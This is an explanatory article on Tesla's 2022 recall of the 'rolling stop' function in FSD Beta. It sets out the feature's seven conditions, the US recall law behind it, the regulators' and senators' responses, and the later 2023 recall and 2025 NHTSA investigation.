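# Tesla's 2022 recall of the "rolling stop" feature in Full Self-Driving Beta

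## FSD Beta, stop signs and US recall law

On 1 February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, published the recall of 53,822 Tesla cars. Their driver-assistance software, a test version called Full Self-Driving Beta (FSD Beta), could take them past stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. Tesla called the feature "rolling stop" and agreed to disable it with a wireless software update. The recall drew notice because the software was working as designed. Tom Krisher of the Associated Press reported that Tesla had programmed its vehicles to do something illegal in most states.

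### A Level 2 system in customers' hands

Tesla first released FSD Beta to a small group of owners in October 2020. Tesla's earlier features could guide a car along a highway from on-ramp to off-ramp, while FSD Beta could also drive on city streets with traffic lights and stop signs. Tesla warned the testers that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and that they had to keep their hands on the wheel (quoted in Tech Brew, 2020). Critics objected from the start because the testers were ordinary customers with no special training.

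The test stayed small for a year. In October 2021 Tesla added a menu that let owners ask to join, and chose among them with a scoring system. Krisher reports that the test grew from about 2,000 vehicles in the third quarter of 2021 to nearly 60,000 by late January 2022. The software cost $12,000 at the time.

Engineers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, according to NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, the system continuously helps with both steering and speed while the driver remains fully responsible for the driving. NHTSA summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor." Level 3 is the first level at which the system handles the driving itself, but a person must still be available to take over. A Level 4 system needs no human driver but operates only within a limited service area.

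In letters to California regulators in late 2020, Tesla wrote that FSD Beta did not make its cars autonomous and would remain a Level 2 feature even after release to all customers, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). Tesla also listed things the software could not recognize or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), which concerns a later recall of the same software, states that the driver is responsible whenever the feature is on, must supervise it constantly, and must steer, brake or accelerate when safety requires it.

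According to an essay from Stanford CIS (2021), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, the Level 2 label fits FSD Beta only in part. The feature functioned as driver assistance because it needed an attentive human, but it was meant to become an automated driving system, and "beta" referred to its stage of development. The difference matters at a stop sign. Simple cruise control leaves the stop to the driver, whereas FSD Beta, when engaged, controlled whether the car stopped, and the driver had to notice and step in.

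### Stop signs and all-way stops

State law determines what a driver must do at a stop sign. California Vehicle Code *Section 22450* (2024) says a driver "shall stop at a limit line, if marked," otherwise before the crosswalk, or, if there is neither, at the entrance to the crossing road. The rule applies even when the road is empty. Shouse Law Group, a law firm, says a driver who slows to 3 mph and rolls through with no traffic around has committed a violation. That speed is well within the range in which Tesla's feature worked.

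Other states appeared to have the same rule. Krisher reported that a spokesman for the Governors Highway Safety Association, the national group for state highway safety offices, knew of no state where rolling stops are legal. He was describing what he knew rather than the results of a review of all fifty states' laws, which may be why Krisher wrote the more cautious "most states".

The recalled feature worked only at all-way stops, where traffic from every direction faces a stop sign and drivers take turns. Under the usual American rule, the first to arrive goes first, and when two arrive together, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right. A full stop makes this workable by giving each driver time to see who arrived first, and it also lets pedestrians cross in front of a stationary car. The Tesla was supposed to roll through only when seven conditions were met, including that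 it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, but the California statute has no such exception.

### Who polices the driver and who polices the car

US states write the rules of the road, license drivers and register cars, and state and local police issue tickets. The federal government regulates the vehicle as a product, mainly through the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act). *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, an NHTSA booklet for car owners, explains that the act lets the agency set minimum standards for things like brakes, tires and lights, and require a recall when a vehicle fails a standard or has a safety defect.

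Where a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, which contains the Safety Act, allows a state to apply only an identical standard. NHTSA does not write stop-sign laws or issue traffic tickets.

The division causes little trouble while a person makes the driving decisions. If a driver rolls through a stop sign in an ordinary car, the driver has committed an offense, but nothing is wrong with the car. If a Tesla did so using the rolling stop feature, an officer would still ticket the driver, who was responsible for a Level 2 car. But the feature also made the behavior a property of the vehicle, identical in tens of thousands of cars, and so within NHTSA's reach. Lawmakers have yet to decide how the two roles should fit together as software takes over more of the driving. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles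 Regulatory Landscape Update* lists how far federal rules should override state and local ones among the questions that Congress is still considering.

Breaking a state traffic law does not by itself make a vehicle defective under federal law, so the federal case against rolling stop had to rest on danger. Neither Tesla's formal account of the defect, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), nor NHTSA's acknowledgment, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), cites a traffic law. Tesla's report describes the risk as a possible increase in collisions, and NHTSA's acknowledgment describes it as an increased risk of a crash.

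### What counts as a safety defect

The Safety Act's definition of a defect is short and rather circular. In the U.S. Code, the term "includes any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment. That list omits design, but the definition of "motor vehicle safety" includes it. Motor vehicle safety means performance that protects people from "unreasonable risk of accidents occurring because of the design, construction, or performance" of the vehicle, and from unreasonable risk of death or injury if an accident happens. A defect requires a recall when it relates to safety in this sense.

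The legal definition of a defect doesn't mention design, which matters here because the rolling stop feature worked as its designers intended. In guidance on automated safety technology, NHTSA (2016) said that a defect can lie in the design, citing a 1975 appeals court decision in a General Motors case known as *Wheels*. The agency's statement on the Tesla recall went further and specifically mentioned intentional design choices.

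*Wheels* also set a test for defects in parts that fail. The part must have a significant number of failures in normal operation, where "significant" means little more than "not trivial". This test suits cracked wheels better than software. NHTSA reads the case law as requiring a count of failures only when the cause is unknown. When the cause is known, as it is when the company wrote the behavior into its own code, a defect can exist before any failure on the road.

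NHTSA does not have to wait for a crash to find that a defect poses an unreasonable risk. The general test is whether the defect is likely to lead to a non-negligible number of crashes, injuries or deaths in the future. The threshold is lower for grave hazards. In a 1977 case about carburetors that could cause engine fires, the court considered even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries too many. Tesla reported that it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths from rolling stops. Under NHTSA's interpretation, this was relevant to the size of the risk but could not settle whether there was a defect.

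A manufacturer can owe a recall for the way a car behaves even when the driver is responsible for every maneuver. According to the 2016 guidance, a partly automated system may itself pose an unreasonable risk if its design makes too little allowance for a distracted or inattentive driver who has to retake control.

All this is the agency's own view, and the guidance states that it lacks the force of law. Whether rolling stop was a safety defect was open to argument, since a car creeping through an apparently clear intersection at jogging pace is much less obviously dangerous than an engine fire. No court had to decide the question, because Tesla made the defect determination itself.

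### The steps of a recall

A recall starts with that determination, which the manufacturer usually makes before NHTSA becomes involved, according to the agency's booklet. Otherwise NHTSA can investigate, request a recall and finally order one. A manufacturer can fight the order in a federal district court, where the agency has to prove that the defect exists and that it relates to safety. Recall documents often use the word "voluntary", which means that the manufacturer acted without such an order. A company that knows of a safety defect is still required to address it.

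The manufacturer then has five working days to send NHTSA a Part 573 report, named after the part of the federal regulations that requires it, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020). The report must identify the vehicles, estimate what share of them have the defect, describe the defect and the danger, give a chronology of the events that led to the determination, and explain the remedy. Tesla dated its determination 20 January 2022 and filed on 27 January, the fifth working day. NHTSA posts recall documents on its website, and most of what outsiders know about how rolling stop worked comes from Tesla's report.

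The manufacturer must then notify owners. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification procedures*, the notice must clearly describe the defect, evaluate the risk, explain how to get the remedy and state that it is free. The manufacturer can choose to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its price less depreciation. When NHTSA acknowledged Tesla's filing, it reminded the company that it could not sell an affected car until it had applied the remedy, and that it had to send the agency eight quarterly progress reports.

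### Why a software update can be a recall

*Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla's customer page on the recall, told owners that they did not need a service appointment. US recall law requires notice and a free remedy, regardless of how the remedy is delivered. NHTSA has treated software and later updates to it as motor vehicle equipment since at least 2016, so dangerous code is a defect in the vehicle and the code that replaces it is the repair.

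NHTSA had raised this point with Tesla months earlier. In September 2021, Tesla released an update to help its older Autopilot system detect emergency vehicles' flashing lights in the dark. The agency was already investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles, but Tesla had not filed a recall. On 12 October, NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla that an over-the-air update requires a recall notice if it mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. The agency asked whether Tesla intended to file one and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds.

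Many updates fall outside the rule. In *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) classifies updates by the car's condition beforehand. An update is a recall if it fixes a safety problem, but not if it makes a reasonably safe system safer. He concedes that people often disagree about how to classify a given update, and expects more such disputes as cars rely more on software. Smith would keep the legal term but distinguish "physical" from "virtual" recalls. A virtual recall takes almost none of the owner's time and can reach nearly every affected car, but in his view an easy fix is no evidence that the fault was minor.

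The old procedure still applies in full. Bloomberg Law's *Over the air recalls carry legal risks for auto manufacturers* points out that the manufacturer has to send owners a letter by first-class mail even if the update has already reached their cars. Tesla planned to start the update in early February 2022 and to mail its letters on 28 March. The letter, *Important Safety Recall*, told owners that Tesla had decided their vehicles had a safety defect. It explained how to check the software version on the touchscreen and told anyone with release 2021.44.30.15 or later to disregard the notice.

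## What Tesla's documents show about the design

In its four-page Part 573 report on rolling stop, Tesla listed the conditions under which a car would pass a stop sign without stopping, under the heading for the cause of the defect. Release notes, the text on the cars' touchscreens and a leak of developer settings add to this account, though some of their dates and details conflict with it.

### Seven conditions joined by "and"

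| No. | Tesla's condition | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner has enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings | The owner's choice |
| 2 | The car is approaching an all-way stop | The place |
| 3 | The car is traveling below 5.6 mph | The car's own speed |
| 4 | The software detects no relevant moving cars near the intersection | Perception |
| 5 | The software detects no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection | Perception |
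| 6 | Visibility is sufficient on the approach | Perception |
| 7 | Every road entering the intersection has a speed limit of 30 mph or less | The place |

Tesla put the word "and" between the conditions, which gives the rule a simple logical form:

roll = setting on AND all-way stop AND speed below 5.6 mph AND no cars AND no pedestrians or cyclists AND good visibility AND limits of 30 mph or less

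Tesla wrote that if any of the seven conditions was not met, the function would not activate and the car would come to a complete stop. An owner could prevent all rolling stops by changing the setting. Even with the setting on, the car would still stop completely if, for example, the software had detected a pedestrian.

Unlike the other conditions, the speed condition was one FSD Beta could meet by braking. Tesla gave the speed through the intersection as 0.1 to 5.6 mph, so the car still had to slow down a good deal. The upper figure is almost exactly 2.5 meters per second, or 9 km/h, so the engineers may have picked a round metric number.

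Under Tesla's perception conditions, pedestrians and cyclists count whether or not they are moving, but cars count only if they are "moving". Taken literally, this means a car waiting its turn at its own stop sign would not have prevented a roll. Tesla may not have meant this. Its release notes for the update that removed the feature, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla starts disabling FSD Beta's "rolling stop" feature with V10.10 update*, refer instead to no relevant "objects", which would include a stationary car. Tesla did not define "relevant" or "near" in either text.

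The release notes also give the speed limit as "below 30 mph", which would exclude a street signed at exactly 30. Tesla's customer page on the recall gives it as "30 mph or less", as does the filing. The filing is probably more reliable, since federal rules required Tesla to describe the defect there.

### What happens when the software is wrong

In *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*, Stumpf (2022) pointed out that the conditions for a rolling stop depend on the car correctly identifying the all-way stop, the speed limits and any traffic. Tesla did not explain whether the car identified all-way stops and speed limits from a map, its cameras or both. According to Not Tesla App's *Update 2020.40.8.11* (2020), Tesla was already using cameras in October 2020 to read speed limit signs and improve its stored data for a separate speed-warning feature.

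The car would roll through a stop sign only if every condition was met, so a mistake in the cautious direction did little harm. If the software mistook a mailbox for a pedestrian, the car made an unnecessary full stop. Missing a real pedestrian was more serious, because the car could then roll through the stop sign if the other conditions were met or seemed to be.

The rule should make a Tesla stop fully at a two-way stop, where the crossing road has no stop sign, but the car could still roll through if the software misclassified the intersection as an all-way stop. If the setting was on, the view was good and the speed limits were low, only the detection of a moving car would prevent the roll. Drivers on the crossing road would have no reason to slow down, and at 30 mph they would cover 44 feet (13 m) every second. A Tesla holding 5.6 mph would take about five seconds to clear a road 24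 feet wide, counting its own length, and in that time a crossing car would travel more than 200 feet. The software would have to detect cars a long way off and predict that they would not brake for a sign. A full stop would give the driver a little longer to look, though it would not correct the misclassification.

The failure is more direct when the software misses a cyclist. Tesla's condition is that the software detects no relevant cyclist, so the condition is met even when the software fails to detect one who is there. The visibility requirement might help if a hedge or a parked van hid the cyclist, because the view would then be poor. Neither that requirement nor the check for cars would help if the cyclist were in plain sight and the software did not recognize them. The software would treat all seven conditions as met, and the car would roll through as its designers intended, leaving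 the driver and the cyclist to avoid a collision.

### A design choice with no warning to the driver

Errors like these would be perception malfunctions, but they were not why Tesla issued the recall. Most recall reports list a fault as the cause, such as a bad weld or a coding mistake. Tesla began its entry by explaining that rolling stop "is designed to allow the vehicle to travel through an all-way-stop intersection" without a complete stop. It did not describe the software as departing from its specification anywhere in the filing. It estimated that 100 percent of the recalled cars had the defect, as one would expect of behavior written into the code, and it listed itself as the manufacturer of the defective component, the firmware.

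In its acknowledgment, NHTSA likewise attributed the behavior to the "rolling stop" functionality, and it filed the recall under self-driving software.

The Part 573 form also has a field for any warning that can occur, which for a mechanical defect might be a noise or a dashboard light. Tesla entered "None". By this account, the car gave drivers no notice that it was about to roll through a stop sign, and they had to work it out from the car's movement. A car whose software had missed the sign might have moved in much the same way at first, so a driver could not easily have told a deliberate roll from an error.

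Tesla could have shown a message when the car made a rolling stop. CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Beta*, a tester's first impressions of the profiles, mentions a notice reading "Waiting for our turn" that appeared when the car got stuck beside a truck near a stop sign. In its general instructions, Tesla told FSD Beta users to be ready to act immediately when crossing intersections, but not that the car might cross one without stopping.

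### Rolling stops under both Average and Assertive

The owner's setting was part of a driving profile, which determined how FSD Beta drove. The three profiles were Chill, Average and Assertive. *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* (Nedelea, 2022) gives the touchscreen text for each. Tesla wrote that Chill would keep a larger following distance and make fewer lane changes for speed, and did not mention rolling stops. Under Average, the car would keep a medium following distance and "may perform rolling stops". Tesla used the same four words for Assertive, which would keep a smaller following distance, change lanes more often and tend to stay in passing lanes.

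The screens bundled rolling stops with other driving behaviors. An owner who chose Average for its following distance also got rolling stops, and little in the name suggested that the car might break a traffic law.

Much of the coverage nevertheless linked the feature only to the Assertive profile. The Verge's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' beta has an 'assertive' driving mode* (2022) names that profile in its headline, although the article also quotes the Average screen. The AI Incident Database, which republishes the article, lists the case under an "Aggressive" driving mode, a name that none of the three profiles had. Fortune (2022) reported that owners could choose an "assertive" mode that sent the car rolling through intersections. A February 2022 letter to Tesla from two US senators, published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2022), also names only the Assertive profile when it describes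 the wording about rolling stops.

A parallel Canadian recall supports what the screens show. Canada's transport department posted it as number 2022-028, covering 68 cars that Tesla employees were using to test the software. Drive Tesla Canada's *Transport Canada recall notice reveals number of cars testing FSD Beta* reports that the recall removed rolling stops from both the Average and Assertive profiles. Tesla's release notes state that the remedy disabled the function "in all FSD Profiles".

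Before the filing became public, it was unclear whether the phrase referred to stop signs, and The Verge's article expressed doubt about this. Streetsblog California (2022) reported on 13 January that some Tesla fans argued the company probably meant optional stops, such as those a driver makes when pulling out of a driveway. Tesla settled the question two weeks later when it told NHTSA that the function worked at all-way stops.

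### When Tesla added the feature and when it removed it

Tesla numbers its cars' firmware separately from the versions of FSD Beta, so the same update can have two numbers.

| Date | Firmware | FSD Beta version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2020 | 2020.40.4.10 | First limited release | Rolling stop introduced, according to Tesla's filing |
| 24 October 2021 | 2021.36.5.2 | 10.3 | Driving profiles added |
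| Early February 2022 | 2021.44.30.15 | 10.10 | Rolling stop disabled |

The Part 573 report gives 20 October 2020 as the start of the feature, but several accounts place it a year too late. The senators wrote that version 10.3 "implemented" it in October 2021, and Fortune dated it to "last fall". Stumpf also gave October 2021, despite citing the Part 573 report. LAist carried a news report with the correct date.

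Tesla at first told owners nothing about rolling stops. Its October 2020 release notes, quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla 2020.40.8.10 Software Update* (2020), listed lane changes, forks and turns but did not mention stop signs. One early tester praised the car for its "full stops", which is consistent with the filing because the car was supposed to stop fully whenever any condition for a rolling stop was not met.

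A year later, with version 10.3, Tesla announced profiles that let drivers "control behaviors like rolling stops", according to Not Tesla App's *FSD v10.3 Release Notes*. The notes describe the profiles as new, but not the rolling stops. Tesla soon withdrew version 10.3 because of a problem with left turns at traffic lights, then a day later issued version 10.3.1, which kept the profiles.

A leak from December 2020 also supports the earlier date, because it shows that an option for rolling past stop signs existed at least ten months before the profiles. A hacker known as "green" accessed FSD Beta's developer mode and found an option called "California Stop", a common name for slowing at a stop sign without halting. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving settings leak reveals myriad of options* reported that Tesla had switched on some of the leaked options by default and had not yet activated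 others. Slashdot's *Tesla Full Self-Driving System's Beta Developer Settings Leaked* (2020) lists "California Stop" among the "FSD defaults", which may mean that the option was on or only that it was in a menu with that name.

The filing is the stronger evidence for when the feature was introduced, because Tesla was writing to its regulator and had no obvious reason to make the feature look a year older than it was. If the filing's date is right, rolling stop was in the software for more than fifteen months before the remedy, although at most a few thousand cars had FSD Beta for most of the first year.

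In its filing, Tesla listed a profile setting as the first of the seven conditions, but also wrote that the function arrived in October 2020, when there were no profiles. The filing, Tesla's customer page, the release notes and press reports don't explain what controlled the function in the year before profiles arrived. Tesla may have enabled it for all the early testers, or for none of them until then. Or Tesla may have described the software as it stood in January 2022 without noting that the conditions had changed. The filing's use of the present tense fits this last reading but doesn't prove it.

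Tesla North and Not a Tesla App give the first public firmware releases as 2020.40.8.10 and 2020.40.8.11, not 2020.40.4.10. This smaller discrepancy doesn't affect which cars Tesla had to fix, because the recall covered 2020.40.4.10 and everything newer.

Tesla removed the function rather than tighten the conditions under which it operated. *FSD Beta 10.10* (Not Tesla App) links the remedy's firmware number, 2021.44.30.15, to version 10.10. Tesla promised NHTSA that later releases would keep the function disabled. For cars that had not updated, Tesla issued a bulletin to its service centers, *Update Vehicle Firmware To Remove Rolling Stop Functionality From Full Self-Driving (Beta)*, dated 2 March 2022. Technicians were to look for the FSD Beta switch on the touchscreen, check the firmware version and update it if necessary.

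Removing the deliberate roll did not guarantee that the software would always stop. When Tesla recalled FSD Beta again in February 2023, NHTSA's list of problems still included failing to come to a complete stop at stop signs, Fortune (2023) reported.

### Who approved it and how many owners used it

Tesla did not name the people who approved rolling stop or give any reason for building it. The senators asked about both, but Tesla's March 2022 reply did not mention the feature, according to Carscoops.

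Tesla arrived at the recall figure of 53,822 by searching its records for US cars that had received the affected firmware with FSD Beta, so the figure does not show how many owners used the rolling stop feature. The count includes cars set to Chill, which would not have made rolling stops if the profile screens were accurate. The earliest car was built in September 2016, four years before the software existed, and Tesla told NHTSA that it had never installed the affected firmware on new cars in production.

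The screens for both the Average and Assertive profiles offered rolling stops. Tesla's filing does not identify the default profile. If it was Average, owners who had never opened the settings could have had the feature on, and the recall could have affected more people than Not Tesla App's *Tesla FSD Beta* suggested. It put the number at a "fairly small amount of users" because only owners who had switched from the default to Assertive would notice a change.

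Tesla also gave no count of how often its cars rolled through stop signs. It reported no warranty claims or field reports about the feature, but a roll that went smoothly would not have appeared in those records. In *Tesla Recall Announced For FSD Not Stopping At Stop Signs* (2022), Nedelea found that some owners said it happened all the time, while others said they had never experienced it. Both groups could have been right, because the behavior depended on the chosen profile, the local speed limits and whether anyone else was at the intersection.

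## What NHTSA, Tesla and Congress did and said

### From a news article to a recall

The Verge published its article on the driving profiles on 9 January 2022. NHTSA officials met Tesla on 10 and 19 January. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, Tesla said the meetings were "to discuss the functionality, including operating parameters". Tesla agreed to disable the feature on 20 January and filed its report on 27 January. Krisher reported that the documents appeared on NHTSA's website on 1 February. Fierce Electronics gives the filing date as the posting date.

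The recall came sooner than some observers expected. On 13 January, between the two meetings, Streetsblog California wrote that the Assertive profile was unlikely to lead to a recall "anytime soon".

Reuters reported that the feature drew attention on social media and that this prompted NHTSA to question Tesla, but it did not cite a document or an official. The timing is consistent with this but does not prove that The Verge's article led to the meetings. The first meeting took place a day after the article, which left very little time to arrange it. NHTSA and Tesla were already in regular contact. The agency was investigating Autopilot crashes into emergency vehicles and a Tesla feature that let people play games on the touchscreen while the car was moving. Tesla's release notes had mentioned rolling stops in October 2021, so NHTSA could have known about them for months. The article may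 have led the agency to raise the issue sooner, or added an item to a meeting already scheduled.

### NHTSA's statement and Musk's answer

When the recall became public, NHTSA said in a statement quoted by Krisher that the Safety Act prohibits the sale of vehicles with defects that pose unreasonable risks, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe". The agency added that it would act immediately if information showed that a safety risk "may exist".

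The statement rules out the defense that software cannot be defective if it does what its designers wanted. A deliberate traffic violation is a defect only if the design choice is also unsafe. The wording is NHTSA's own, since the act's definitions do not mention intent.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, disagreed on Twitter the same day. He wrote that "there were no safety issues" because the car "simply slowed to ~2 mph" and continued if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians. Tesla had disbanded its media relations department and did not immediately answer reporters' questions, so Musk's post was the closest available substitute for a company comment.

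Tesla's letter to owners contradicts Musk's statement about safety. In it, Tesla declared a safety defect and warned that entering an all-way stop without a complete stop "may increase the risk of collision". Tesla also gave the speed as up to 5.6 mph, which is compatible with Musk's figure if he meant a typical roll and the letter gave the maximum, although Tesla published no data on how fast its cars usually went. Recall letters follow a legal formula, so the wording may not reflect what Musk or Tesla's engineers believed. But a company that saw no safety defect had no duty to recall the cars, and could have made NHTSA prove its case before a judge. Tesla may have decided that keeping a small convenience did not justify a legal dispute.

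### Did NHTSA have the authority?

In *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, a blog post announcing his Forbes column on the subject, Brad Templeton (2022) wrote that the recall gave NHTSA "a very bad new power". He explained why in a comment under the post a few days later, while conceding that the question of authority was not settled. In his view, NHTSA's job is to decide whether a car is safe to sell. He said it had never banned a car for being able to reach 100 mph, or for having a cruise control that could be set to that speed. Nor had it objected that an ordinary car will drive past a stop sign if nobody brakes. Tesla's system braked for the driver, and he argued that NHTSA was faulting it for not braking to a full stop.

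Streetsblog California had used nearly the same examples almost three weeks before the recall became public. It noted that no car company had ever been prosecuted for installing an engine capable of more than 100 mph or held responsible for customers who sped on cruise control. Streetsblog considered this a gap in the law, while Templeton thought it was a limit NHTSA should respect.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineering professor who works on autonomous vehicle safety, discussed the division of powers between NHTSA and the states in the same Streetsblog article. He spoke before the recall, so he was not responding to Templeton. He said the arrangement "gets complicated" once the car takes over some of the driver's responsibility. NHTSA could call a design unsafe because it broke many state laws, he said, but it could not enforce those laws itself.

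The text of the Safety Act favors NHTSA over Templeton. It defines a defect to include a defect in performance, which fairly plainly covers how a car behaves at a stop sign when its own software is controlling the brakes. The definition makes no exception for behavior that the driver could have overridden. NHTSA's 2016 guidance had also covered systems that leave the driver responsible. On paper, then, NHTSA already had this power, but Templeton's argument about practice is stronger, because NHTSA's statement cited no earlier recall of a feature for deliberately breaking a traffic law.

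His comparison with cruise control is weaker than it looks. A driver who sets cruise control to 100 mph has chosen that speed and can read it on the dashboard. An owner who selected the Average profile made one choice in a menu, and the software then decided at each intersection whether to stop. That decision is easier to attribute to the car. Still, letting cruise control go to 100 mph is also an intentional design choice, and arguably an unsafe one. NHTSA did not explain in its statement why it would object to one and not the other. The act requires the risk to be unreasonable, which leaves much to the agency's judgment.

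Koopman describes enforcement correctly but is slightly wrong about when NHTSA can intervene. The act requires an unreasonable risk, and breaking state law is at most evidence of one. The distinction between breaking state law and posing an unreasonable risk came up again a year later.

### The senators' questions

On 8 February, a week after the recall became public, Democratic Senators Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey wrote to Musk (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2022). They called the recall a step forward but said that it should never have been necessary and that Tesla should not build features "that do not follow the rules of the road". This standard is stricter than NHTSA's because it would rule out even a violation that harmed nobody.

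Besides asking how Tesla came to design and approve rolling stops, the senators asked for:

- a detailed list of the features in each driving profile, including any that Tesla had removed;
- any current feature that broke traffic laws or let drivers direct the car to break them, with its purpose and any crashes linked to it;
- any such feature that Tesla had already withdrawn, and whether it had dealt with NHTSA and sent owners a recall notice at the time.

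Taken literally, the second request would also cover ordinary cruise control set above the speed limit, the example Templeton used. The third request was about quiet fixes, like the Autopilot update that NHTSA questioned in October 2021.

The senators wanted answers by 22 February. Tesla replied on 4 March in a letter from Rohan Patel, its senior director of public policy and business development. Shepardson, who first reported the letter for Reuters, wrote that Patel defended Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, saying they help customers "to drive safer than the average driver in the U.S." Patel also stressed that both systems needed the driver's constant attention. Blumenthal and Markey told Reuters that the letter was "just more evasion and deflection".

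They returned to the subject on 8 May 2023, in a letter that five other senators also signed (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2023). The letter was mainly about Tesla's use of arbitration agreements, which keep disputes with workers and customers out of court. The senators also repeated their 2022 question about features that break traffic laws and wrote that Tesla's response "failed to answer this question". They quoted Tesla's reply that it released products only after a safety review had given it "a critical level of confidence", and called that review a sham.

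The public learned about rolling stop partly because Tesla named it on a touchscreen. An answer to the senators' question would have been useful because there were few other ways to find out whether the software contained other deliberate violations that no menu mentioned.

### The 2023 recall

By the time of the second letter, Tesla had recalled FSD Beta again. This recall, 23V-085, covered 362,758 vehicles, almost seven times as many as the first. In the report NHTSA published, Tesla now mentioned traffic law when describing the defect, but still connected it to crash risk. Tesla wrote that the software could, in rare cases, "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs", and that a crash might then be more likely unless the driver stepped in.

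Tesla listed four situations. The car might go through an intersection on a light that had been yellow for some time, fail to adjust its speed properly where the limit changed, or go straight from a turn-only lane. The fourth was "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position" at some stop signs, particularly when nobody else was at the intersection.

Read literally, that last phrase concerns only how long the car stayed stopped, since a car in a static position has already stopped. Fortune's account of NHTSA's concerns referred to cars that did not come to a complete stop, and the seven senators wrote of cars "rolling through stop signs". A very short stop can look like a roll to a bystander, and the word "perceived" let Tesla avoid conceding that its cars had failed to stop. The filing doesn't show which description was right.

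| | Rolling stop recall, 2022 | FSD Beta recall, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 53,822 | 362,758 |
| Cause entered by Tesla | The design of the function | Not reported |
| Warning to the driver | None | General alerts about the duty to supervise |
| Remedy | Function disabled | Software improved |

Tesla was also less willing this time. NHTSA raised its concerns on 25 January 2023 and asked for a recall. After numerous meetings, Tesla decided on 7 February to carry one out "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". The 2022 owner letter contains no such reservation. Because Tesla agreed to the recall, NHTSA again avoided a court test of its authority.

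Tesla knew of no injuries or deaths from these behaviors. It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related, the earliest from May 2019. FSD Beta did not reach customers until October 2020, so at least the earliest claim must have concerned other software.

### The 2025 investigation into traffic violations

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by Teslas using the software, by then called FSD (Supervised). NHTSA's *ODI RESUME* (2025), the opening document, estimates that 2,882,566 Teslas were equipped with it. NHTSA had linked 58 incidents to the software. Fourteen involved crashes or fires, and 23 people had been injured.

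Most of the reports fell into two groups. In one, cars drove into intersections against a red light, and six of these cases ended in collisions with other vehicles. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there. In the other group, cars moved into lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Cars also went straight on from turn-only lanes, one of the problems Tesla had promised to improve in 2023.

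NHTSA had to explain how a car could be at fault for traffic violations when the driver was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws. It said its investigation would concentrate on whether the software acted so unexpectedly that a driver had no real chance to supervise it. The same reasoning would have applied to the rolling stop recall, because Tesla had reported that the car gave no warning of the behavior. It also answers part of Templeton's objection, because a driver who sets a cruise control too high is not surprised when the car speeds.

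In December NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01 (2025)*. The number of reports had risen to 80, made up of 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports. The agency defined the alleged defect as the software responding to signals, signs or lane markings in a way that "may constitute a traffic violation", or failing to give the driver adequate warning. It asked Tesla to list every alert a driver receives when the software does something that may break the law, and to say for each crash whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Stop signs were not among the main complaints, but the request covers Tesla's "Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control" feature.

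Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. A week earlier, Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could process about 300 a day, according to a memo from NHTSA (2026). The agency gave it until 23 February for that part of the response. Tesla asked for more time on 19 February and got it the next day, Electrek (2026) reported. After a third request, NHTSA granted another partial extension on 20 March, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026).

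The investigation appears to have remained open in late 2026. News coverage up to November does not mention NHTSA closing it or upgrading it to an engineering analysis, the next stage. NHTSA upgraded a different FSD investigation in March 2026, which Electrek explained concerns crashes in poor visibility.

### Chosen violations and errors

Tesla deliberately programmed the rolling stop, a traffic violation, and said so in its filing. The red-light cases look more like errors. Some drivers complained that the car failed to detect or display the right signal, and nothing in NHTSA's documents suggests that Tesla meant its cars to run red lights. NHTSA's theory of surprise covers both, but Tesla could remove the rolling stop with one update, whereas a perception error may return in another form.

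Speeding is harder to classify. On 16 October 2025, nine days after the investigation opened, Tesla brought back a driving profile called "Mad Max". Tesla wrote in the release notes that "the more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed" (quoted in EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding*, 2025). Within a day, people had posted videos of cars going more than 15 mph over the limit and rolling through stop signs. NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the profile (Shepardson, *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode*, 2025).

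Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* argued that because Tesla's cameras can read the signs, the software must be "deliberately choosing to break the law". That goes too far for stop signs, because a camera that can read a sign may still miss one, and software that has recognized a sign may still brake badly. The argument is stronger for speed, because Tesla wrote that the profile raises the maximum, though the quoted notes don't include how far above the legal limit a car may go.

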